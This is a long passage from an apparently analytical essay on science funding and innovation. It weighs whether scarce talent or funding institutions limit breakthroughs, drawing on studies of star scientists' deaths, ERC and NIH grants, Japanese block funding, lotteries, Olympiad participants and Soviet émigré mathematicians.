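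When North American university libraries adopted new cataloguing rules, many journals moved to different shelves, so scientists came across unfamiliar ones while browsing. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) found that, after the change, younger scientists were more likely than older ones to publish work that broke with earlier research. The study attributes this to younger scientists having fewer long-standing collaborators to whom they owed their time. If so, an older scientist may be willing to consider a new idea but too committed to existing projects to pursue it.

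A more recent study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), asked scientists whether they would pursue research ideas that AI systems had generated. Those with more citations, more publications or longer careers were less willing to adopt the ideas. Scientists at every level preferred ideas that resembled their own earlier work. This preference could narrow a field if its leaders also applied it when reviewing everyone else's proposals. But choosing your own work is different from judging what others should do, and successful scientists may turn down the AI ideas because they already have plenty of good ones.

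The evidence on age is mixed. Younger scientists seem quicker to use new ideas, but that is far from showing that older scientists prevent others from using them. In the plate tectonics case, older scientists took the early risk.

### Crowded fields and famous papers

Established work may also crowd out new ideas even when no individual scientist blocks them. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers each year, a growing share of its citations went to papers that were already famous. The list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it.

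Chu and Evans think the cause is limited attention. A researcher in a field with 500 new papers a year can look at most of them and may notice a strange but promising one. In a field with 50,000, she can't, so she relies on the well-known papers that everyone else cites. Authors and reviewers also find it easier to understand a new paper if it clearly extends one of those. This can happen even if star scientists don't discourage anyone, and the death of a star scientist would not fix it.

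If talent is scarce, as the rival explanation holds, the obvious remedy is to train more scientists. A funder that did only this would get more papers, but if Chu and Evans are right, each new idea would be less likely to get noticed. Total breakthroughs could still increase, but more slowly than the number of scientists. Dividing a large field into smaller communities might help, although the results on the deaths of star scientists suggest that small, close-knit communities can also be unwelcoming.

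The pattern could also arise because fields usually grow as they age, and an older field may have fewer fundamental discoveries left to make. Its most famous papers would then stay at the top of the list because nothing as important had come along since. Citation data alone cannot easily show whether a field's researchers are overlooking important new papers or producing few of them.

### How early winners become incumbents

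Part of leading scientists' advantage may start with a lucky grant. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) tested this in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, which studied a Dutch programme for scientists who had recently finished their doctorates. The sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect, the tendency of recognition to go to people who already have it, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew.

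Bol and colleagues had every applicant's review scores, so they could compare people who had just made the funding cut-off with people who had just missed it, which was impossible in the HHMI study. Luck must often have decided which group an applicant was in.

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The researchers found no evidence that the first grant led to better research, which then earned the winners later grants. Later panels seem to have treated the first grant as a sign of quality in itself.

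Part of the gap arose because applicants who had narrowly missed the first grant were less likely to apply for others afterwards. Some of the difference would therefore have remained even if reviewers had ignored past awards. The newcomers in the study of star scientists' deaths similarly stayed out of subfields where they expected to do badly, apparently without anyone having to turn them down.

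The Dutch study shows that the funding system can turn a small difference between two young scientists into a large one. It does not show that the favoured scientists went on to exclude new ideas, or that the money would have produced more if the funder had spread it more evenly. Concentrating money on a few people could be sensible, even when luck partly determines who they are, if large laboratories do better work per euro than small ones. Otherwise, the funder loses the work of equally promising people who gave up after a single rejection.

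## What happened when funders changed the terms or the way they choose?

The HHMI study couldn't show which of the programme's terms mattered, or how much of the gain came from picking strong scientists. Other funders have changed fewer things, or have kept data on rejected applicants. Studies of these funders have found less encouraging results, but they mostly measured how novel the work was over a few years, not whether it led to discoveries.

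### Whom the European Research Council chooses

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support what it called "high-risk/high-gain" research in every field. Applicants still have to describe a project, but they choose their own topic and team. Grants last about five years and average about €2 million. Between 2007 and 2013 the ERC funded about 4,400 of about 43,000 applications.

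At the ERC, a panel of scientists first reads short proposals and CVs, and keeps just over a fifth of the applications. Outside specialists then help the panel judge the full proposals, and about half of those win funding. The ERC reminds panel members that it wants risky work but leaves the decisions to them. One member advised applicants not to be fooled by the slogan about risk and to remember feasibility.

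In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), Veugelers, Wang and Stephan analysed 10,036 of these applications. (Reinhilde Veugelers sat on the ERC's governing council from 2013 to 2018.) They had no access to the proposals, so they measured the novelty of each applicant's earlier papers. A paper counted as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scored higher if the two journals were usually cited alongside very different sets of journals. About 14% of applicants had published a paper in the most novel 1% of their field during the previous five years, and 27% had published one in the most cited 1%.

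In the raw figures, applicants with a highly novel paper did about as well overall as everyone else. They did worse when the researchers compared applicants in the same field and country with similar numbers of publications. That adjustment is reasonable, because a scientist who publishes a lot is more likely both to have a highly novel paper and to win a grant. The table converts the study's estimates into chances of success for a scientist who would have a 10% chance with neither kind of paper.

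| Papers in the previous five years | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor top-percentile | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Both | 15% |
| Top-percentile only | 20% |

A record of novel work therefore counted against successful scientists too, but panels gave much more weight to citations than to novelty. The penalty was smaller when the researchers counted the most novel 5% of papers instead of the top 1%. Reviewers in the endocrine competition had likewise objected mainly to the most novel proposals.

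On the same conversion, a novel record lowers an early-career applicant's chance of success from 10% to 6.8% and an established applicant's from 10% to 7.3%. That difference is small and could easily be random, but Veugelers and colleagues emphasise the larger penalty for early-career applicants. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), keeps this emphasis and adds that the penalty was worse for applicants outside the top host institutions.

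Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that many of these applicants probably work across two fields and need more than one panel to judge them. She accepted that such projects have a slightly lower chance of funding, and said the ERC was trying to correct this. Veugelers and colleagues cite an Australian study of more than 18,000 proposals, which also found that the more fields a proposal combined, the less likely it was to win funding. If Leptin is right, sending each proposal to the right mix of experts would help more than recruiting bolder reviewers. The ERC has also stopped using feasibility as a criterion in the first step, but data from 2007 to 2013 can't show whether that has helped.

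### What a European grant changes

The ERC study also used difference-in-differences to test whether winning a grant made scientists' work more novel. It compared how winners' and losers' chances of publishing a highly novel paper changed between the five years before applying and the five years after. Winning had no detectable effect for established scientists. Early-career winners did better relative to the losers, but much of that difference came from a fall in the losers' chances.

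In the comparison with early-career applicants rejected at the second stage, about 40% of the estimated effect came from winners' work becoming more novel and 60% from rejected applicants' work becoming less novel. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that panels don't reward novelty and were preparing safer applications. More than a third of unsuccessful early-career applicants apply to the ERC again.

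Another possible explanation is that young scientists' work usually becomes less novel over these years, as they settle into a subject, and that the grant protected the winners from this. In that case, funding more people would produce more novel work. But if rejection caused the decline, the competition itself made some scientists more cautious, and a larger competition could make more of them cautious. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would need to compare the applicants with similar scientists who never applied.

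The early-career result also depends on how novelty is measured. It disappears if the researchers define a novel paper as one in the top 5%, or if they use the more common measure, which is based on pairs of journals that are unusual but not unprecedented. The losers had cut back on extremely novel papers but not on moderately novel ones.

Winning an ERC grant had no detectable effect on whether a scientist published a top-percentile paper. This doesn't necessarily contradict the HHMI study, because HHMI's investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, and the ERC study followed applicants for five years at most. The ERC study also recorded only whether a scientist had at least one such paper, so it would have missed an increase from two to six. It is better evidence that the ERC's winners were already successful than that its grants don't help them.

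### Competition in Japan

Japanese professors receive block funding from their universities, without a proposal or a review of past results, and can also compete for project grants. The block funding was modest in the early 2000s, at roughly $15,000 to $35,000 a year for a professor's whole group. Because both kinds of funding exist in the same system, researchers can compare projects that relied on each.

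*Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) surveyed Japanese professors about how they had funded the research behind a particular paper. The analysis covers about 1,300 papers from 2001 to 2006. The researchers classed a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the university, and measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combinations of cited journals were.

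They found that competitively funded papers were more novel on average, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, although they had expected competition to produce more conventional papers. But the difference depended on the scientist's status. Among senior researchers, competitively funded papers were 0.60 points more novel on the study's scale than block-funded ones, while among assistant professors they were 0.34 points less novel. Assistant professors wrote more novel papers than their seniors under block funding, but less novel ones under competitive funding.

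Women's papers showed a similar reversal, but women led only 5% of the papers, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers defined competitive funding differently. Scientists outside Japan's seven most prestigious national universities also seemed to gain less from competition, but that difference could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether competition selected different projects or changed them once they were under way. They reasoned that funding couldn't have altered the course of projects that had gone as planned, so any difference in novelty among them must have come from selection. Competitive funding was still associated with more novelty overall in these projects, which suggests that panels had picked novel ideas. For assistant professors, the disadvantage was larger in projects that had changed course, perhaps because they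 felt bound by what they had promised in their applications. The researchers call the assumptions behind this test "perhaps heroic", and a scientist who expects to need a grant may have planned something safe from the start.

These projects were not randomly assigned to competitive or block funding. Senior professors may have saved ambitious projects for grant competitions and used block funding for routine work, which would make competitive funding look better even if it had no effect. Controlling for a project's budget did not change the results, but budget doesn't fully capture ambition. For the same kind of bias to explain the results for assistant professors, they would have to have used block funding for their boldest ideas because they expected panels to reject them. In that case, replacing block funding with competitive grants, as Japan has been doing since 2004, would still be a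 problem because those ideas would lose their source of funding.

### Time without more money

Funders rarely vary the length or size of grants enough for researchers to study the effect of either. For *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) instead asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to imagine receiving a grant that they could spend on any research. They randomly set the grant's value between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Each professor then chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow.

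| Change | Share of professors who chose it |
|---|---|
| Increase the size of current projects | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Longer grants made professors more likely to choose riskier projects, but only if they had tenure. Professors with larger grants were more likely to expand current projects and less likely to try something unrelated. A grant 15% to 30% longer or larger, about as much as funders might realistically offer, changed the share of professors choosing a given option by only one or two percentage points.

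The tenure result seems to conflict with the European one, where only early-career scientists became more adventurous after winning. This may be because an ERC grant is prestigious enough to help a young scientist get a permanent job, and so gives her the security that Myers and Tham found she needs, while an imaginary grant does not. The studies also measured different things, stated intentions in one and published papers in the other, and a professor who says she would take risks may still publish conventional papers.

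In a second exercise, Myers and Tham estimated how much money professors would give up to have longer to spend the rest. They assumed that the value of a grant of amount $A$ and duration $D$ is proportional to

$$A^{\gamma} D^{1-\gamma}$$

and estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.8. This means that a 1% increase in money is worth about four times as much to a professor as a 1% increase in time. The amount she would give up for one more year is then roughly

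$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \times \frac{A}{D} = 0.25 \times \frac{A}{D}$$

For a grant worth $200,000 a year, this comes to $50,000, which is also the study's average.

This is discouraging for funders who hope that longer grants alone will encourage exploration. But the extra year in the survey came with no extra money, so a professor who accepted it would have to make the same sum last longer. The survey also didn't test Manso's model, because it didn't vary what happened at renewal. Every grant in it came with complete freedom to choose projects, so the survey can't show what that freedom is worth. Only 3.3% of the professors contacted completed the survey, although their publication and funding records were similar to those of the professors who did not.

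Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms matter mainly by changing who applies. Professors who can easily raise money elsewhere, for example, care less about a grant's length. A funder that offered longer, smaller grants would therefore attract different scientists, and could easily mistake how these scientists already work for an effect of the new terms.

### The NIH's own version of investigator funding

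In 2015 the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, launched an investigator award called MIRA. NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)* page lists stability, flexibility and a better chance of important breakthroughs among its aims. According to Genes to Genomes, a blog for geneticists, MIRA lasts five years, compared with four for most of the institute's R01s, and NIGMS generally promises to adjust a scientist's budget at renewal instead of ending it. In return, the scientist would probably get less money than she could from several R01s.

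NIGMS has been lenient in renewing MIRA awards, as promised. NIGMS (2022) reported that it renewed 86.0% of the MIRA awards that came up, compared with 45.3% of R01s. Scientists who applied to convert an R01 into a MIRA succeeded 52.0% of the time, so getting into the programme was not much easier than renewing an R01. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, MIRA renewal rates were 94% for established scientists and 72% for those who had joined as early-career researchers, compared with 48% and 33% for R01s.

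In the earlier example based on Manso's model, exploring became worthwhile once the funder renewed at least two-thirds of the scientists who failed. MIRA probably meets that threshold for established scientists. Only 6% of them lost their awards, so if at least 18% failed, NIGMS must have renewed at least two-thirds of those who failed. Among newer scientists, 28% lost their awards, and that risk may still discourage some of them from exploring.

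It is much less clear whether MIRA holders have done better research. In an initial comparison that FASEB describes, established scientists with MIRA published more papers a year than matched scientists with R01s. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from other NIH institutes, which should have left them more time for research. But the numbers of papers and applications are weak evidence about breakthroughs. MIRA was also open at first only to scientists who already had two or more R01s or one large award from NIGMS, and those who chose to apply may have differed from those who kept their R01s in ways that matching cannot correct.

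### Asking for bold proposals

A funder can also keep its terms and change what it asks reviewers to look for. The Swiss National Science Foundation's Sinergia programme, for example, is meant for collaborative, interdisciplinary and breakthrough research. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) studied all applicants to the programme. Scientists with a record of novel work were more likely than others to apply, but reviewers rated them lower and they were less likely to win funding. Veugelers and colleagues describe a similar study of French programmes for new research areas, in which such scientists applied more often but were no more likely to be funded.

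Funding agencies complain that scientists don't send them risky proposals. In the Swiss and French studies, scientists with a record of novel work did apply, at least when the programme asked for them. But the studies judged applicants by their past papers, and a scientist with a novel record may have sent in a cautious or poor proposal.

The US National Science Foundation went further and let programme officers award small exploratory grants for risky ideas without sending them out for review. According to an evaluation by Wagner and Alexander, which Veugelers and colleagues summarise, several of the funded projects had transformative results, but officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available. They may have been as cautious as a review panel, or they may have seen few good ideas.

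### How would scientists use the scores?

A funder could also change how it combines reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments*, the experiment in which biomedical researchers tended to favour proposals that had divided reviewers, estimated how much those researchers valued disagreement. The 313 participants in the main study had all held NIH grants. Each ranked sets of four real proposals, whose titles appeared above 30 invented reviewer scores.

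The average score mattered far more than disagreement. Raising a proposal's average by one standard deviation increased its chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, while the same increase in the variance of its scores added only 1.8. This means participants would accept an average 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance.

Even so small a preference could change a close decision. In the earlier example, an unusual proposal with scores of 1, 1 and 5 lost to a conventional one with three scores of 2, because the lower average wins on the NIH's scale. The unusual proposal's average is 2.33 and its variance is 3.56, so its adjusted score is

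$$2.33 - 0.1 \times 3.56 \approx 1.98$$

which just beats 2.00. Panels are larger than this, but the calculation shows why the change would mainly affect proposals near the funding line. The experiment's authors estimate that it would reverse about 5% of funding decisions if funders used the preferences of all the participants, and 10% if they used those of the participants with the most relevant expertise.

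It is surprising that the experts liked disagreement more, because specialists in the endocrine competition gave harsher scores. But a specialist may find more faults in a proposal and still understand why other specialists would disagree about it. Participants also gave low and high scores about equal weight, whereas the reviewers in Lane and colleagues' competitions had moved further towards low scores than towards high ones. However, those reviewers were revising their own opinions, while the participants here were weighing a finished list.

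Budget changes also affected which proposals scientists chose. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four of ten proposals, then learned they could fund only three. They tended to drop a proposal that had divided reviewers. When they could fund a fifth, they were not especially likely to add one that had divided reviewers. If funders behave the same way, a temporary budget cut could remove risky projects that a later increase would not bring back.

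The experiment measured only scientists' choices. Reviewers may disagree because an idea is bold, or because only one of them noticed a fatal mistake.

### Golden tickets and lotteries

A more drastic response to disagreement is the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal whatever the others think. Some foundations have tried it, according to *Choose Your Moments*. The unusual proposal in the example would win easily under this rule, since two reviewers thought it exceptional. The idea works only if reviewers have strong opinions worth following and are willing to use the ticket on something risky, because using it on a proposal the panel would have funded anyway changes nothing.

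The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the NIH randomly decide which study sections get golden tickets, then compare the novelty and impact of projects funded by sections with and without them. This would test the rule properly, whereas tracking only the projects that won on a golden ticket would not show what the panel would otherwise have funded with the same money.

Some funders now use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak applications and the funder picks at random from those the reviewers consider about equally good. The case for a lottery is strongest near the funding line, where scores are a poor guide to which of two projects will do better. A lottery may also save reviewers' time and prevent them from favouring familiar names in the final choice. Funders can see within a year how it affects who wins, but any effect on discoveries would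 take much longer to appear.

A lottery cannot help applicants whom reviewers have already screened out. At the ERC, applicants with a novel record faced a penalty at both stages, so a lottery that replaced only the second stage would have left the first-stage penalty in place. It would have helped novel applicants without a top-percentile paper, who lost ground mainly in the second stage, more than those with one, who lost ground mainly in the first.

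Lotteries could also let researchers measure what a grant does for a scientist, because winners and losers differ only by luck. Comparing them would avoid the selection effect that complicates the HHMI study. It would not show whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel does. To test that, a funder would have to divide similar applications at random into two pools, let a panel choose from one and draw lots in the other, and compare the results.

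### The trials Azoulay proposed

In May 2023 Azoulay, in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, proposed four randomised trials that the NIH could run within its normal grant process.

| What the NIH would do for a random group | Cost | Time to results |
|---|---|---|
| Tell R01 holders that their renewal applications must not contain preliminary data | low | one grant cycle |
| Extend R01s by one to five years, and say so at the start | high | one grant cycle |
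| Let some review panels use quadratic voting | low | immediate |
| Drop yearly progress reports and encourage R01 holders to follow their research wherever it leads | low | one grant cycle |

Under quadratic voting, each reviewer has a fixed number of points, and giving a proposal $n$ votes uses $n^2$ of them. A reviewer with nine points could give one vote to each of nine proposals or three votes to a single one. Reviewers can therefore strongly support an unusual proposal, but only by giving up much of their influence over the others. The quadratic voting trial is the only one of the four that would change how the NIH chooses proposals. The only result the NIH could see immediately would be whether panels had picked riskier projects.

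The second and fourth trials would separate long funding from freedom, which HHMI combines. In the earlier example based on Manso's model, though, neither was enough without the other, so scientists in both trials might reasonably carry on as before. Adding a fifth group that received both would cost little more to set up than the second trial, and would show whether the combination has an effect that neither has alone.

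The trials might also have to be large. Myers and Tham found that realistic changes in a grant's terms moved professors' choices by one or two percentage points. The NIH would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, if about half of scientists take risks anyway. That is about seven years' worth of the grants in Azoulay and Greenblatt's data. Detecting a ten-point difference, about the size of the largest gaps they found at renewal, would take only about 400 people in each group. So the NIH would do better to test a big change on a few hundred scientists than a small change on thousands.

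The NIH once came close to running the second trial. Its MERIT award extended grants without another competition, but only for applicants with scores in the top 2 percentiles. Azoulay knows of no rigorous evaluation of the award. He also doubts that review panels hold back the scientists who are best at impressing them.

Funders have begun to take more interest in experiments of this kind. In 2023, according to *Choose Your Moments*, Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were working with the Novo Nordisk Foundation on an experiment that compared rules for choosing projects, and in 2024 the UK set up a government unit to study how research funding works. But the evidence from Europe, Japan and the NIH still comes from comparing scientists without random assignment, and the two American experiments that did use it asked people about imaginary grants. When the Institute for Progress wrote about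 golden tickets after the British unit opened, it was still describing a trial that the NIH could run.

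## How strong is the case that talent is the scarcer input?

Experiments with funding terms reveal little about how much a field depends on very able people. Economists have studied this by following colleagues, departments and whole fields that suddenly lost or gained such people.

### Coauthors of stars who died

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 elite life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They found 5,267 coauthors of these scientists on the staff of American medical schools, about 47 per scientist. They matched nearly all of these coauthors with similar coauthors of elite scientists who were still alive, then compared the two groups' papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

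After a star's death, the coauthors' weighted output fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group. Some of this loss was papers they would have written with the star, but their output without the star also fell, by 5.3%. The decline grew over time, became statistically clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. Across 47 coauthors, a 5.3% loss each equals the work of two or three of them, and the star's own work is also lost.

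The talent explanation predicts such a lasting loss. The simpler explanation, that the deaths left gaps in teams that were in the middle of a project, fits the evidence less well, because the average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last about nine years before the death, and close or recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than the rest.

If the stars had mostly helped their coauthors get grants, rather than supplying them with ideas, their deaths would have moved money to other scientists at little cost to science as a whole. Azoulay and colleagues found no larger losses among the stars' former trainees, or among coauthors of stars who had recently served on NIH panels. The panel result is weak evidence because only about five of the 112 stars had served on one. The researchers also could not test whether stars had influenced journal editors on their coauthors'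 behalf.

The evidence that coauthors were missing the stars' ideas is somewhat better. The study's estimates imply that output fell by about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's, and by 6.5% for the others. (The study's text gives 12.2% for the closest group, which does not match its table.) Coauthors of the most cited stars lost about 11% of their output, compared with 3% for coauthors of less cited ones, while the size of a star's grants made no clear difference. The gaps for topic and citations are both on the border of statistical significance, so they suggest this explanation but do not prove it.

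### Can both studies of star deaths be right?

This study and the later one by Azoulay and colleagues measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. This one counted all the papers by a star's coauthors, including those outside the star's subfields. The later study counted everyone's papers in those subfields, and found that outsiders made up for the papers that the star's collaborators no longer wrote after the star died.

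The two sets of results can both be true. Suppose, using numbers invented to resemble them, that a star's coauthors write 100 papers a year, 40 of them in the star's subfield. After the star dies, they write 92, 32 of them in the subfield, and outsiders write 8 more papers there instead of on other topics. The coauthors' output has fallen by 8% overall and by 20% in the subfield. The subfield still gets 40 papers a year, but science as a whole gets 8 fewer.

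The real figures may well follow this pattern, since the newcomers in the later study did not publish more in total. A star's death therefore probably reduces the total number of papers slightly, which favours the talent explanation. Such a death could still lead to more breakthroughs, because the newcomers' papers in the subfield were unusually well cited.

The two studies also tested different kinds of gatekeeping. The earlier one examined whether coauthors had benefited from a star's influence, but had no data on people whom that influence might have kept out. Azoulay and colleagues recognized this gap, and ended by suggesting that when one group of scientists shrinks after a death, another may slowly grow to replace it.

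### Scientists and buildings in Nazi Germany

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings at German universities. Starting in 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents, and during the Second World War bombing destroyed some university facilities. Departments suffered these losses to different degrees, so Waldinger could estimate the effect of each.

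A 10% loss of human capital, meaning scientists, lowered departments' output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the fall persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary. Departments could rebuild but apparently could not find equally good scientists to replace those they had lost.

The scientists who remained may not have become less productive. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, summarise two other studies by Waldinger, which found that the dismissal of stars harmed their doctoral students but not their colleagues. This differs from the American results on coauthors, although colleagues in the same department often work on unrelated subjects. In *Superstar Extinction*, coauthors at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere,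 but sharing the star's topic seemed to matter. If the dismissed stars' colleagues were unaffected, most of the lasting damage to German departments came from losing the dismissed scientists and the students they would have trained.

This is strong evidence that able scientists are hard to replace, but the world lost less research than German departments did, because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their work. Waldinger's comparison also leaves out funding rules, which can make scientists far less productive than they could be, even if people matter four times as much as buildings.

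Buildings and equipment may matter more now than they did in the 1930s. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes research on fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment had a large and persistent fall in output. A scientist who has spent years building an instrument cannot order another, so replacing equipment can also depend on scarce skills.

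### Gifted teenagers who did less research

Deaths and dismissals remove existing scientists, but talent could also be scarce because gifted people never enter research. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, looked for such people among 4,710 participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad from 1981 to 2000. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which national teams of school students attempt six hard problems for a maximum of 42 points. Because everyone faces the same problems, the scores allow a rough comparison of talent across countries. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean problem-solving ability in the teenage years, whether innate or gained through practice.

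Scores predicted later careers even within this very able group. Each additional point was associated with a 1-percentage-point increase in the chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the top ten departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. That ratio fits the idea that exceptional ability matters most for exceptional work, but it is rough because only about nine participants, or 0.2%, won the medal.

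Agarwal and Gaule then compared participants from different countries who had achieved the same score in the same year. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to get a doctorate in mathematics. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule took the last two percentages directly from a logarithmic model, which overstates them somewhat. A standard conversion turns 34% into about 29%. Participants from middle-income countries fell between the two groups.

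The study estimates that Olympiad participants would have produced about 10% more publications and received 17% more citations if all of them had done as well as those from rich countries. The participants published more than 15,000 papers, so the gain would be roughly 1,500 papers over many years, which is small for the whole of mathematics. The case for finding talented people in poorer countries therefore rests mostly on the few who might have done outstanding work. But the study compares countries only on doctorates, publications, citations and jobs, not on Fields Medals or other signs of exceptional achievement.

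The Olympiad also misses anyone who never had the chance to compete. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of participants and 64% of gold medallists. Agarwal and Gaule think many gifted children in poorer countries go undiscovered, although finding them could be expensive.

The study could not establish why participants from poorer countries did less research. Local universities may be worse, mathematics may pay too little, or students may enter the contest to win a university place, with no wish to become mathematicians. Medallists from poorer countries were no more likely than other medallists to be found in other academic fields or in visible jobs in industry, so there is no sign that they went into other kinds of research instead.

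If weak universities and low pay are to blame, the result supports both explanations. Mathematics would gain from having more of these people, as the talent explanation claims, but they are missing because of the institutions around them. Reforming grants for established scientists would not help a 19-year-old who cannot afford to study. A fellowship might help, and Agarwal and Gaule suggest both fellowships and recruitment by leading universities.

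### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

None of these studies shows what a field gains when talented people arrive. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that they could think of no experiment that would measure the benefits of having a star. Borjas and Doran quote that remark and then use the collapse of the Soviet Union to study a large influx of highly skilled people.

For most of the twentieth century, the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and the two sides specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every one in statistics. After 1992, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. Those 336 averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the 29,392 Americans already in the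 field.

At first American mathematicians were delighted. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, was from a group that had done a lot of work on such problems.

Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians working on Soviet-style subjects did worse after these arrivals, although they should have gained the most if new ideas were what American mathematicians needed most. The quarter of Americans whose subjects overlapped most with Soviet research published about 4,000 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, compared with about 5,060 expected from their earlier careers. By one measure of overlap, this group's papers in the most cited 10% fell by about 18%, and those in the most cited 5% by about 15%. The estimates for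 papers in the top 1% are too imprecise to show whether there was a fall.

Americans who wrote papers with the émigrés avoided the fall in highly cited work, but they did not produce more of it than before. They had chosen to work together, so this may be due more to who they were than to the benefit of collaborating.

The most likely reason for the losses is that the number of jobs hardly changed. Departments that award doctorates in mathematics had 6,008 full-time staff with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number fell in the leading 82 departments. Unemployment among new recipients of American mathematics doctorates reached 12% in 1991. Young mathematicians in Soviet-style subjects became much more likely to stop publishing, while the effect on older ones was far smaller. The émigrés' students did well, but Borjas and Doran's rough calculation suggests that these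 gains were smaller than the losses among students of the affected Americans.

To find out whether the country gained overall, Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers Americans would have published if the émigrés had not come. They used a different method for each of the two periods below.

| Papers a year in the United States | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
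| Published by Americans already in the field | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés | 371 | 433 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from expected | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that there is no evidence of a large increase in total output. They also think the émigrés' own highly cited papers made up for some, and perhaps all, of those that Americans no longer wrote.

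The institutional explanation predicts this displacement, but the institutional constraint here was the limited number of paid posts. The study contains no evidence that cautious reviewers or short grants held mathematics back. Money for more posts might have let the field keep both groups. Arthur Jaffe, then head of mathematics at Harvard, and the university's president asked 54 foundations to help pay for the Soviet mathematicians' transition, and all refused.

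The long-run figures also support the talent explanation more than Borjas and Doran's conclusion suggests. At the average rate, 336 Americans would have published about 134 papers a year. If each émigré had replaced one average American, the country would have gained the émigrés' 433 papers and lost those 134, for a net gain of about 300. The estimated gain was 284, which is nearly 4% of the expected total, from a group about 1% as large as the existing workforce. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 610, so the data are consistent with both this account and no gain at all. The figures for the 1990s give the talent explanation less support, because the Americans' losses then seem to have been larger than the émigrés' contribution.

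Agarwal and Gaule accept that bringing more people from poorer countries into mathematics could displace others in the same way. They argue that this would still be worthwhile because knowledge advances faster when the most talented people hold the posts. That is reasonable if selection works well, but most of the American losses fell on people at the start of their careers, whose ability was hardest to judge. A field that loses many of them may be short of talent 20 years later.

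### What if the problems are getting harder?

Progress may be slow because scientists have already solved the easier problems, which would have little to do with either talent or institutions. In many economic models, the growth rate is the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. If a country grows at 2% a year with 100 researchers and later at the same rate with 400, productivity per researcher has fallen by three-quarters. Agarwal and Gaule cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found sharp falls in research productivity in a range of industries.

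The economist Benjamin Jones proposed one reason, which he called the burden of knowledge. Scientists have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. Someone who starts independent research at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years to make discoveries. If her training lasts until 33, she has 32 years, a fifth less, even though her ability and funding are the same. She can shorten her training by specialising more narrowly, but then she will need collaborators who know the rest. *Superstar Extinction* notes that scientists form teams partly to pool expertise in this way. A discovery that once took one person may now take five, which means fewer discoveries per researcher even if all five are as able as the one.

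A falling yield cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose a researcher's yield is the product of her ability, the share of her potential that the funding system lets her use, and how easy the problems are. The invented figures below show three ways the yield could halve.

| | Ability | Share of potential used | Ease of problems | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
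| Funding terms get worse | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The field recruits less able people | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Problems get harder | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

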